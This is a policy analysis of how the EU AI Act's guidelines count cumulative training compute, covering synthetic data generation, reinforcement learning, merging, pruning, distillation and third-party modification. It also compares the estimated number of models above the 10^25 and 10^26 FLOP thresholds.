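*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary web text, rephrased web text, newly written textbooks and mixtures of these, using more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters trained on up to 200 billion tokens. Models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone, at least for larger amounts of data. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on textbooks alone was clearly worse.

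A speed-up of that size easily pays for the generation. Kang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter generator. For a one-billion-parameter model with a third of its data rephrased, generation adds 78% to the cost of training:

(7 / 1) × (1/3) / 3 = 0.78

If synthetic data allows the model to reach the same loss with only a tenth to a fifth as many tokens, generation and training together take 18% to 36% of the compute needed with web text alone. Less compute therefore counts toward the threshold, even though generation counts in full.

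The advantage is probably smaller for a leading developer. Kang and colleagues compared their mixtures with unfiltered web text, which is a weak baseline. Datology AI reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on BeyondWeb needed 7.7 times fewer tokens to match one trained on RedPajama, a lightly curated web dataset, but only 2.7 times fewer to match one trained on Nvidia's synthetic data. Kang and colleagues also found that a high share of synthetic text worked less well for the largest models they tested, and their experiments were far below frontier scale.

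The choice of tests can also exaggerate the benefit. Niklaus and colleagues used a generator to turn web pages into tables with a question and answer attached. A model trained on the results scored 18.7 points higher on one reading-comprehension test than a model trained on DCLM, a well-filtered web dataset, but it scored lower on two tests of common sense. Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge that part of the reading-comprehension gain may come from training on text that resembles the test.

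### Larger generators rarely write better rephrasings

The EU count rises in proportion to the size of the generator, but the quality of rephrased text doesn't. Kang and colleagues had Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rewrite the same web pages, then trained about 200 one-billion-parameter models on mixtures containing 0.5% to 20% of the rewritten text. The 8-billion-parameter generator produced better text than the 3-billion one. The 70-billion generator used nearly nine times as many operations per token as the 8-billion one, but its question-and-answer text was only about as good and its plain rewrites were consistently worse.

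Niklaus and colleagues tested five sizes of Google's Gemma 3, each of which turned web pages into maths problems. They trained models of four sizes on 21 billion tokens, half of them synthetic, and averaged the results of 12 tests (higher is better):

| Trained model (parameters) | Generator: 0.27 billion | 1 billion | 4 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 10.96 | 12.14 | 11.50 | 11.49 | 11.50 |
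| 1.2 billion | 13.80 | 15.31 | 15.06 | 14.68 | 14.76 |
| 2.9 billion | 13.80 | 15.97 | 14.75 | 16.40 | 15.72 |
| 6.2 billion | 14.39 | 16.85 | 16.69 | 17.06 | 16.69 |

Moving from the smallest generator to the one-billion-parameter model improved the score in every row, but scores showed no clear trend with larger generators. Repeating a run with different random numbers moved the score by 0.16 to 0.49 points, so many of the remaining differences are probably noise.

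The prompt mattered much more than the generator's size. With the same one-billion-parameter generator, different prompts produced scores from 11.81 to 15.31. A larger generator did help with one complicated prompt, which told the model to analyse and plan before rewriting. With that prompt, the four-billion-parameter generator scored 14.58, against 13.72 for the one-billion-parameter one.

Datology AI found that rephrased data improved when the generator grew from one to three billion parameters, but only marginally more at eight billion. The three groups disagree about where the improvement stops, but none found a good reason to rephrase text with a generator larger than about 12 billion parameters. A developer that rephrased the same text with a 400-billion-parameter model would add at least 33 times as much generation compute to its regulatory total and probably get no better data.

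This result may not hold for harder material. A small generator can turn a page into a quiz because the answers are on the page, but it can't write a correct proof that is beyond its ability. According to Tramel, phi-4 beat GPT-4o, which generated much of its training data, on difficult science and math tests. He also cites an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. Replacing a fifth of the general data with reasoning data raised its coding score from 41% to 50%. After reinforcement learning, the gap was wider on another coding test, where the model trained with reasoning data scored 32% and the one without it scored 13%. For harder material, the extra compute for a strong generator may well be worth it.

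### How much strict filtering helps

Neither Kang and colleagues nor Niklaus and colleagues varied how much of the output they discarded, so their results don't show how far stricter filtering improves a model. A simple calculation shows why the benefit should diminish. Suppose sample quality follows a normal distribution and the developer can measure it perfectly:

| Share kept | Average quality of kept samples, above the overall mean | Generation compute per kept sample |
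|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 1 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.80 standard deviations | 2 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.75 standard deviations | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.67 standard deviations | 100 |

Keeping one generated sample in a hundred instead of one in ten takes ten times the compute but improves average quality by only about half. Real scores are imperfect, so the true gain would be smaller.

Strict filtering can do harm if it makes the data too uniform. Niklaus and colleagues compared maths problems from two small generators, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2. In a sample of 1,000 outputs from each, every Qwen 3 output had a complete problem and solution, compared with 68% for SmolLM2. Yet models trained on the SmolLM2 data did better. The researchers attribute this to repetition in the Qwen 3 data. In a sample of 10,000 Qwen 3 outputs, more than three quarters began in exactly the same way. A filter that rejected every incomplete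 solution would have removed about a third of the better dataset. However, this comparison doesn't test filtering directly, since the generators differed in other ways too.

A low share of kept samples can also mean that the kept data is unusually valuable. If a generator solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts, the developer discards 99 failures to get one solution. For code, a program can run each attempt and reject the failures with little compute. The one solution may teach a model more than 100 answers to easy problems, because it shows something models rarely get right. The share of samples discarded therefore isn't a reliable measure of how much compute was wasted.

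### Attempts during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the generator and the trained model are the same size and all of the data is synthetic, so the ratio simplifies to 1 / (3k). If the algorithm learns from every attempt, generation uses a third as much compute as the updates. The algorithm can learn from failed attempts by making the behaviour behind them less likely. But many algorithms learn by comparing scores, so they learn nothing when all attempts at a problem get the same score. If only one attempt in ten is useful, generation uses 3.3 times as much compute as the updates.

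Searching for good answers can raise the ratio much further. The Go program AlphaGo Zero used its neural network to suggest moves, then searched through possible continuations to find better ones. It trained on these improved moves, and the stronger network guided the next search. By Erben and colleagues' figures, searching for a move took about 540 times as much compute as training on it. AlphaGo Zero surpassed every earlier Go program, including those trained on human experts' games.

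The returns in language models can be large too. Epoch AI cites R1-Zero, a reasoning model by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. By the earlier loss formula, increasing pre-training compute by 20% would cut a compute-optimal model's reducible loss by only about 3%.

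Epoch AI also compares OpenAI's o1-high with GPT-4o, which it believes was the starting model for o1-high. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of difficult science questions and o1-high scored 77%, though the additional training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. This evidence is weaker because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the starting model or the compute. Some of the improvement also comes from o1-high spending longer on each answer.

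These gains depend on a good starting model. Tramel cites research suggesting that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies patterns the model already learned in pre-training. Mathematics and science questions also suit this kind of training well because their answers are easy to check. Even so, the gains are large enough to justify counting the attempts, since leaving them out would make the count a worse measure of capability.

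Under the public-data exemption, a developer that published its model's attempts could argue that they are publicly accessible synthetic data and leave out the compute that produced them. The guidelines don't rule this argument out. However, the Commission's reason for the exemption doesn't apply here, because the developer knows which attempts its own model made.

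## Compute inherited from other models

A developer can transfer what one model has learned to another by training the second on text the first generated, or by reusing the first model's parameters directly. When a developer reuses parameters, the EU adds the compute that trained them to the new model's count. This inherited compute can be hundreds of times what the developer uses to make the new model, even if the new model is much weaker than the old one.

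### What passes from one model to the next

The simplest way to reuse a model is to copy all of its parameters and continue training, for example on text in another language. The new model starts with everything the old one learned.

In pruning, the developer deletes the parts of a large model that affect its outputs least, such as whole layers, then trains the rest for a while to recover lost performance. Merging combines several models of the same design into one, most simply by averaging each parameter's values across them. In distillation, a smaller model can learn from a larger one's outputs alone, without copying any of its parameters.

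| Practice | What passes into the new model | EU count at 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing from existing parameters | All of the parameters | Adds the earlier training in full |
| Pruning | The parameters that the developer keeps | Adds the parent's training in full |
| Merging or averaging | A blend of several sets of parameters | Adds the training behind every set |
| Releasing successive versions | All of the parameters, with updates | Adds each round of training |
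| Distillation | What the student learns from the parent's outputs | Leaves out the parent's training |

Paragraph 121 of the European Commission's guidelines covers merging, averaging and "weight initialisation", which means starting from existing parameters (weights). The provider must add the compute that trained those parameters to the cumulative count. The paragraph doesn't mention pruning, but a pruned model also starts from existing parameters, so the rule presumably applies to it too.

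Counting inherited compute makes sense for continued training because it stops a developer from resetting the count partway through. Two consecutive runs on the same parameters also produce roughly what a single longer run would, so their total compute is a fair indicator of capability, which it isn't for merged or pruned models.

### Merging two runs

Suppose a developer trains two models separately, with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, and then merges them, which takes almost no compute. Neither original model reaches the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the merged model's count is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk.

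If both runs were compute-optimal and the merged model is no better than either of them, its inflation factor is 2. For the factor to be 1, the merged model would have to be as good as a single compute-optimal run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The loss formula used earlier for overtrained models predicts that such a run has about 12% less reducible loss than a run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If merging cut the reducible loss by 5%, the merged model would match a compute-optimal run of about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still below the threshold.

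Citing a 2024 study by Khalifa and colleagues, Erben and colleagues argue that merging two independently trained models doesn't increase capabilities in proportion to their combined training compute. They also warn that counting all of that compute could discourage a useful technique. They don't estimate the size of the gain, so the inflation factor for a typical merge is uncertain, but if they are right it is above 1.

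A developer could instead keep the two models separate and send each question to whichever is likely to answer it better. Erben and colleagues note that such a combination can outperform each model in it, but they wouldn't add up the compute, because no parameters change. Paragraph 121 doesn't apply either, since the developer hasn't combined any weights. Each model's compute count then stays at 6 × 10^24 FLOP, even if the pair works better than the merged model would.

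### How often to count a shared base

Averaging two networks parameter by parameter usually gives a useless model if they started from different random parameters, because they can learn the same things with their internal units in a different order. Developers therefore often merge models derived from the same base model.

For example, a developer trains a base model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP and makes three copies. It trains one on code, one on mathematics and one on foreign languages, using 10^24 FLOP for each, and then averages the three models. The developer has used 7 × 10^24 FLOP. But each branch took 5 × 10^24 FLOP counting the base model, so adding the three branch totals gives 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, because the base is counted three times.

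The guidelines don't specify which figure to use. The better reading is to count the base once, because the figure in paragraph 121 is the compute used to train the combined weights, and the developer used the base's share only once. Erben and colleagues also recommend counting a shared base once and adding the compute used separately for each branch.

Adding up the training compute behind each model would give absurd results when a developer averages checkpoints from a single run, which Erben and colleagues describe as common in frontier development. For example, a developer might use 6 × 10^24 FLOP for a run and average the last ten checkpoints, saved at intervals of 1% of the run. The total would be 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly ten times what the developer used.

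Erben and colleagues are less consistent about mixture-of-experts models built from existing ones. They recommend counting only the compute of the largest component model, because the combination mostly reuses abilities that its parts already had. Ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each would therefore count as 10^25 rather than 10^26. But they say much the same about averaging, for which they recommend adding up the compute. Under their rules, two models trained separately with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each count as 1.2 × 10^25 if the developer averages them, and as 6 × 10^24 if they become experts in one network.

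They concede that counting only the largest model could let a developer hide compute. If one model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and nine others took 8 × 10^24 each, the combined model would stay below the threshold even though its parts took 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total. They know of no evidence that developers do this, and would reconsider the rule if developers started. Paragraph 121 does not limit the count to the largest model, so the EU count would be the full 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

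The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, the industry brief described earlier, would also add up all the training compute if the developer trains the combined model further. It doesn't cover models that a developer averages and releases without further training.

### A pruned model with its parent's count

Pruning can inflate the count far more than merging. Erben and colleagues estimate that pre-training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest Llama 3 model, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If a developer prunes a model like this to 8 billion parameters and trains the result on a trillion tokens, that training takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. The small model's count is still about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly 800 times as much.

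The loss formula gives a dense model with 8 billion parameters an equivalent compute of at most 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, however much text the developer trains it on. The pruned model's inflation factor would then be at least 115. The formula describes models trained from scratch on ordinary text, and parameters taken from a strong parent may well be a better starting point. But for its equivalent compute to reach the threshold, the pruned model would have to match a compute-optimal model trained with 30 times the formula's limit. How close a real pruned model comes depends on how much the developer deletes and how long it trains the remainder. The 98% cut in this example is drastic, and a smaller one would preserve more of the parent's ability.

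Paragraph 121 doesn't provide for counting only part of the parent's compute. A provider might argue that the surviving 2% of the parameters should bring only 2% of that compute with them, or about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which would match the model's capability much better. But the compute can't be divided cleanly between the surviving and deleted parameters, because the parent's developer adjusted them all together, and the deleted ones influenced what the others learned.

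### The same small model, made by distillation

If the developer distils the parent instead, the student inherits none of the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, because paragraph 122 exempts the compute used to train a parent model for distillation.

In one common form of distillation, the parent reads the training text along with the student and supplies its own probabilities for every next token. The student learns to match these probabilities, which contain more information than the single token that actually follows. The table compares four ways of making an 8-billion-parameter model with a trillion tokens of text. It assumes that the parent has 405 billion parameters and that its forward passes count:

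| Starting point | Training | Cumulative count (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | Text only | 4.8 × 10^22 |
| Random parameters | Text with the parent's probabilities | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| Parameters pruned from the parent | Text only | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Parameters pruned from the parent | Text with the parent's probabilities | 3.9 × 10^25 |

The pruned models may be better than the others after so little training. But a distilled student trained for ten times as long might match or surpass them, and its count would still be only 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer that wants to stay below the threshold therefore has a reason to start from random parameters and use more compute.

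The boundary between the two methods is also blurred. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small 2019 language model, as an early success of distillation. It kept 97% of the capabilities of its parent, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of BERT's training compute. But its developers copied every second layer of BERT into it before training, instead of starting from random parameters. Under paragraph 121, DistilBERT would therefore inherit all of BERT's training compute, and its count would be about 103% of BERT's instead of 3%.

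Exempting the parent's training can also make the count too low. According to Epoch AI, that training largely determines what the student can learn, and leading developers now routinely distil their smaller models. Meta, for instance, trained the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models with help from a much larger model, Behemoth. The exemption for training reward models raises a similar problem. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers partly credited such models for their system's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

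Erben and colleagues offer the best argument for leaving out the teacher's training compute. Nobody knows how to convert that compute into an improvement in the student, even if the developer published everything about the teacher. A student of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP isn't as capable as its teacher, and adding the whole figure would repeat the error in paragraph 121's treatment of pruning. One teacher can also train many students, and the full amount would then be counted for each of them.

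### Whether the teacher's forward passes count

Epoch AI divides the compute behind a distilled model into three parts: training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to produce the outputs the student learns from. The guidelines clearly include the student's training and exclude the teacher's, but they don't mention running the teacher.

The compute used to run the teacher probably counts. Paragraph 122 exempts only the compute used to "train" the parent. If the teacher writes text and the developer keeps that text private, paragraph 120 requires the provider to count the forward passes that generated it, as with any other synthetic data. If the teacher only supplies probabilities for existing text, a provider could argue that these aren't synthetic data. But the general rule in paragraph 119 covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and the student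 learns directly from these probabilities.

Running a large teacher can take more compute than training a small student. For each token, the 405-billion-parameter teacher uses about 8.1 × 10^11 operations in its forward pass, while training the 8-billion-parameter student uses 4.8 × 10^10. If both are counted, the student's total would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 11.7 trillion tokens, and Meta used around 15 trillion to train Llama 3 8B. Distillation can therefore take a small model over the threshold even if the compute used to train the teacher isn't counted.

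Codistillation, in which the teacher and the student train at the same time, makes it harder to decide which compute counts toward the student. Epoch AI notes that Meta used it for one of the Llama 4 models. A single forward pass through the teacher can help train both models, because the teacher's own training needs it and the student can learn from the resulting probabilities. A provider could find support in the text for claiming that the pass is exempt as part of the teacher's training, and the European Commission could find support for replying that the pass also contributed to the student.

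Paragraph 122 applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", which appears to refer to self-distillation, where a model learns from its own earlier outputs. Taken literally, the phrase would let a provider leave out a model's pre-training compute by distilling the model into itself. The Commission can't have meant that, because paragraph 119 specifically includes any compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters.

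In a note on the guidelines, the law firm DLA Piper writes that distilled and quantised versions of a model above 10^23 FLOP must take the original model's compute into account. This is right for quantisation, which stores the same parameters with fewer bits, but it contradicts the guidelines on distillation. For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, paragraph 122 explicitly excludes the original model's training compute. For the 10^23 threshold, the provider counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's own parameters, and training the original model doesn't update the distilled model's parameters. Another law firm, Slaughter and May, doesn't make this claim in its summary of the guidelines.

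DLA Piper's conclusion that smaller variants remain covered could still be correct in some cases, for another reason. In paragraph 23, the Commission defines "model" broadly, so that a provider's later work on a model counts as part of the same model. It lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. If the Commission treated a distilled version as the same model as its parent, the duties that apply to the parent would also apply to the distilled version, regardless of its own training compute. A distilled model with its own large pre-training run would more naturally be a separate model.

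### How the JRC study treats helper models

Erben and colleagues apply their test, which counts parameter updates and training inputs that depend on the model's current state, to the preference training of Tülu 405B, the open model mentioned earlier. That training involves five steps:

1. Several outside models, and the model itself, answer a set of prompts.
2. A strong model such as GPT-4o rates the answers.
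3. The developer pairs better answers with worse ones and discards the rest.
4. A frozen copy of the model, called the reference model, calculates how likely it would be to give each answer.
5. Training makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, with the reference model's figures as a baseline.

Step 5 updates the parameters, so it counts. Erben and colleagues also count step 4, because its results are useless for training any other model. They exclude the first three steps, because other developers could train on the same rated answers. The European Commission would count the compute used to write the answers in step 1, including the discarded ones, unless the developer published them.

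The difference is negligible for Tülu because its preference training used so little compute. In distillation, where the teacher processes trillions of tokens, the difference could determine whether a model crosses a regulatory threshold. Erben and colleagues count the teacher's forward passes if the teacher supplies probabilities, but not if it generates text.

The study's distinction is hard to defend when the teacher is frozen and the text is fixed. The teacher's probabilities then don't depend on the student, so a developer can store them and train a family of small models on them. By the study's test, they are a reusable dataset. There is a stronger case for counting the compute the teacher uses to rate text the student has just written, because those ratings become less useful as the student changes.

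Erben and colleagues are stricter than the Commission about models that train together. They would count the compute used to train and run a helper model if it and the main model improve in response to each other. A value function, which estimates during reinforcement learning how well an attempt is going, seems to qualify, since it usually has to be updated as the main model changes. The Commission lists value functions as exempt auxiliary models, so a developer can leave out the compute used to train one, even if the value function is as large as the main model.

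### When another company modifies a model

On its own, paragraph 121 would require a small company that fine-tunes an open model to count the compute used to train the original, even if that was 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. In most cases this doesn't matter, because the European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative criterion is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

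The Commission made the limit relative because a larger model takes more compute to train on the same amount of data. If the modifier trains the whole model in the ordinary way, a third of the original compute covers about a third as many tokens as the original developer used. For a parent model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The company that pruned this parent and trained the result with 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP would be far below the limit and have no duties as a provider, despite the model's high compute count.

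If the company doesn't know the parent model's compute and can't estimate it, the limit is fixed at a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for models with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for other general-purpose models. A company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the same parent would therefore become a provider if it didn't know the parent's compute and couldn't estimate it, but not if the parent's developer had published the figure.

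A company above the limit has to document only its own changes and data if the original was an ordinary general-purpose model. If the original carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties.

A criterion based on compute misses efficient modifications. DLA Piper reports seeing institutions materially change a model's capabilities with small datasets and far less than a third of the original compute. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on a test of school mathematics with only about 2% more compute. If another company had done the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, which took about a fifth of the pre-training compute, it would have stayed below the one-third limit while producing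 a model that was far better at reasoning.

Overtraining makes this worse because it raises the original model's compute, which raises the amount that others can use before they become providers. Someone could train the Commission's 600-million-parameter Model C on nearly 12 trillion more tokens without reaching a third of its original compute.

Pruning raises the opposite possibility. Removing most of a model changes its capabilities significantly, and the Commission doesn't say the change has to be an improvement. If the Commission didn't apply the one-third figure, a company that had cut a leading model down to a weak one could take on systemic-risk duties for the result. The company could contest this, but the Commission says it will consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold, and the pruned model's inherited compute would count against the company.

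The rule fits merged models badly, and the guidelines don't settle what counts as the modification. Suppose a third company merges two open models from different developers, each trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The merged model has a count of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but the company has used hardly any compute. If only the averaging counts as the modification, the company isn't a provider, and nobody has to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold. If the second model's training compute also counts, the company is far above a third and becomes the provider of a model with presumed systemic risk.

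It can also be unclear who made a modification. The Commission suggests looking at who controls the parameters, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model through the original provider's online service. According to the CADE Project's summary, the AI Office's later answers to questions also link responsibility to the degree of modification and control over the resulting system. If the original provider keeps control, the customer's fine-tuning could be part of the provider's own model and add to its compute total.

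California's law has no one-third criterion. It adds the compute from later modifications to the original run's total, which works well for a developer that keeps improving its own model. But the law defines a frontier model by reference to a single original run, so it offers little guidance on merged models. It also doesn't specify whether a run by a different company counts in full.

### Successive versions and variants

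Most companies update a model several times after its release. In its draft guidelines, the AI Office proposed treating an update by the same provider as a distinct model if it used more than a third of the relevant threshold's compute, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the upper threshold. The European Commission dropped this test from the final text, under which a model's life begins with its large pre-training run and anything the provider later does to it counts as part of the same model.

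Compute therefore accumulates as the provider releases new versions. A model initially trained with 7 × 10^24 FLOP and then updated four times, with 10^24 FLOP each time, reaches 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP with the last update. The provider must track the total and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. Counting the total is reasonable if each update builds on the one before, since the latest version then contains the results of all the training.

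The calculation is harder when versions branch from a common base. A provider might train a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and make five variants for different customers, using another 10^24 on each. Each variant then took 7 × 10^24 FLOP to train. But if all five are one model, as paragraph 23 suggests, their combined training compute is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting each variant separately makes more sense, because none of them benefits from the other four rounds of training, but the guidelines don't rule out the larger total.

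The broad definition also makes pruning less of a problem for the company that trained the parent model. If the parent is above 10^25 FLOP, its provider already has systemic-risk duties, and a pruned version counts as the same model. The provider has to include the pruned version in its risk assessment, which may be more work than that version warrants, but it doesn't have to repeat its duties for a second model.

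The Frontier Model Forum's proposal that developers report only their best variant every six months would reduce this work further. Developers could choose it by benchmark results or by their own overall judgement. The Forum argues that assessing every variant would be extremely expensive and reveal little more.

This would spare a developer from filing separate reports on pruned or merged variants that are weaker than the base model's best version. But the Forum acknowledges that variants can differ in what they do well, as well as in overall quality. A version trained for laboratory biology might score below the general-purpose version on most benchmarks and still be the one a regulator most needs to see. The Forum lets the developer decide whether to file extra reports on such variants.

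## How many models are caught without matching capability

Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of why models without matching capability exceed the thresholds. Public estimates of training compute suggest that, of the 33 models known to be above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, at most about six were caught because of compute that added little capability, and that considerably more were caught because the threshold is outdated.

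### The known models above 10^25 and 10^26

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The newest entries on its list date from mid-2025. Only two have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26). The Claude estimate is speculative, and Epoch AI's range for it, 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, includes values below 10^26. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler identified one model with an officially reported count above 10^25 FLOP and three more that outsiders had estimated to be above it, though they thought a handful of others might exist.

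To find the models, Epoch AI reviewed recent releases from seven developers with enough chips for a training run above the threshold, then searched public rankings of test scores and the most-downloaded large models. If a developer had published a model's size and training data, or its hardware and training time, Epoch AI calculated the compute from those. For many closed models, it estimated compute from test scores, using curves fitted to models with known compute. When Epoch AI checked this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For eight of the 33 models, it gave no figure and only judged that the developer's resources and the model's quality imply a run above the threshold. Epoch AI believes another 22 models are below the threshold but couldn't confidently rule them out.

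An estimate based on test scores can't reveal training compute that added little capability. If a developer used 3 × 10^25 FLOP on a model that scores like a typical model trained with 9 × 10^24, this method would put it at 9 × 10^24 and leave it off the list. The list also doesn't follow the EU's definition of cumulative compute. Epoch AI adds up pre-training and post-training but leaves out synthetic data generation, and it counts a base model and its variants once.

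The estimates also have wide margins of error. Epoch AI describes the "confident" estimates in its main database as accurate within a factor of 3 and the "speculative" ones within a factor of 30, while the European Commission allows providers an error of 30%. Whether a model is listed can depend on one assumption. The developer of Inflection-2.5 reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But Inflection-2.5 outperforms Inflection-2, which the developer had reported training with 10^25 FLOP, so Epoch AI assumed that the newer model took at least as much compute and listed it.

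### Forecasts to 2028

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will pass each threshold. It projects the total compute available for AI, assigns part of it to training released models, and divides that part among models of different sizes.

Their median growth rate for total compute is about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two very different estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with weights they admit are subjective. They assume that training released models takes 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026 and 30% after that. The largest run each year takes roughly 5% to 50% of the training compute. The rest is distributed as it was from 2017 to 2023, when models in each tenfold size range together received about ten times as much compute as those in the range below. Each model in the higher range is also about ten times larger, so each range has roughly the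 same number of models.

The table gives their median forecasts of the total number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| Threshold (FLOP) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 23 (18–27) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 0 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |

The forecast has been accurate so far, but it hasn't been tested hard. Kumar and Manning checked it against 2020 to 2023 and found every observed count within their intervals, but they had fitted the model to data from those same years. Their median for the end of 2024 was 23, and Epoch AI had found 24, although they had set the size of that year's largest run to match the real one. The count of 33 models in mid-2025 is close to 34, the midpoint between the medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. Only two models are known to be above 10^26,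 which looks slightly low against a year-end median of 7, but some of the eight models without figures may also be above it. Epoch AI's list ends too early to test the forecast for later dates.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one. This central estimate is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both groups used the same database, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. Erben and colleagues are far less certain. Their intervals for the number of models above 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 run from 25 to 2,007.

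These totals all differ from the number of models that regulators supervise. Kumar and Manning point out that some models are never offered in the EU, that video generators may not count as general-purpose, and that the duties may not apply to models already on the market in August 2025. Companies that modify existing models could instead raise the number supervised.

### Real models near each threshold

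The loss formula used earlier for overtrained models gives the equivalent compute of any dense model whose size and amount of training data are known. The table shows the results for eight models near the two EU thresholds. Models A, C and E are the Commission's unnamed examples. The token counts for the five largest models are derived from their parameter counts and Epoch AI's compute estimates.

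| Model | Parameters (billion) | Tokens (trillion) | Counted compute (FLOP) | Equivalent compute (FLOP) | Inflation factor | Position by count | Position by equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.8 | 3.3 | 7.5 × 10^22 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 3.3 | Below 10^23 | Below 10^23 |
| Model C | 0.6 | 36 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^21 | 81 | Above 10^23 | Below 10^23 |
| Model E | 1.7 | 36 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^22 | 34 | Above 10^23 | Below 10^23 |
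| Llama 3 70B | 70 | 15 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.7 | Below 10^25 | Below 10^25 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72 | 18.3 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 4.3 × 10^24 | 1.9 | Below 10^25 | Below 10^25 |
| Pangu Ultra | 135 | 13.6 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^24 | 1.3 | Above 10^25 | Below 10^25 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 340 | 8.8 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 1.02 | Above 10^25 | Above 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 15.6 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.07 | Above 10^25 | Above 10^25 |

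Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 39 tokens per parameter, so compute-optimal training would have reached the same loss with only about 6% less compute. Pangu Ultra, which Huawei released in 2025 and trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, is the only model here that passes 10^25 FLOP solely because of overtraining.

Pangu Ultra could also be on either side of the 10^25 threshold. At the Commission's margin of 30%, a provider that reported 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could have a true total as low as 7.7 × 10^24. Qwen2.5 72B's count is below 10^25, but a total 30% higher would be just above it. At the lower threshold, Model C could fall below 10^23, while Model A stays below even at the top of its range. Model E, Nemotron-4 340B and Llama 3.1 405B stay on the same side of the thresholds regardless of the margin.

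Most other recent open models are either far from the 10^25 FLOP threshold or too complicated for the formula. The final training runs for the whole Olmo 3 family of 2025 took an estimated 1.6 × 10^24 to 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the family's 32-billion-parameter model accounts for at least an eighth of the lower figure, its equivalent compute is above 10^23 FLOP, so using equivalent instead of actual compute would not move it across either EU threshold. Many large open models are mixture-of-experts designs, for which Tramel found an average of 614 training tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, a model would reach 10^25 FLOP with about 52 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens. Its equivalent compute would be 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP if only active parameters mattered, but close to 10^25 if all parameters did, which seems more likely.

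### What test scores suggest instead

Test scores measure capability more directly than loss does. When Epoch AI tested its method on models with known compute, it also produced a figure for how much compute each model's scores would normally imply:

| Model | Counted compute (FLOP) | Equivalent compute from the loss formula | Compute implied by test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 |
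| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 4.3 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 or 4.6 × 10^25 |

Llama 3.1 405B has two figures because Epoch AI tested it once on its own and once with the rest of its family.

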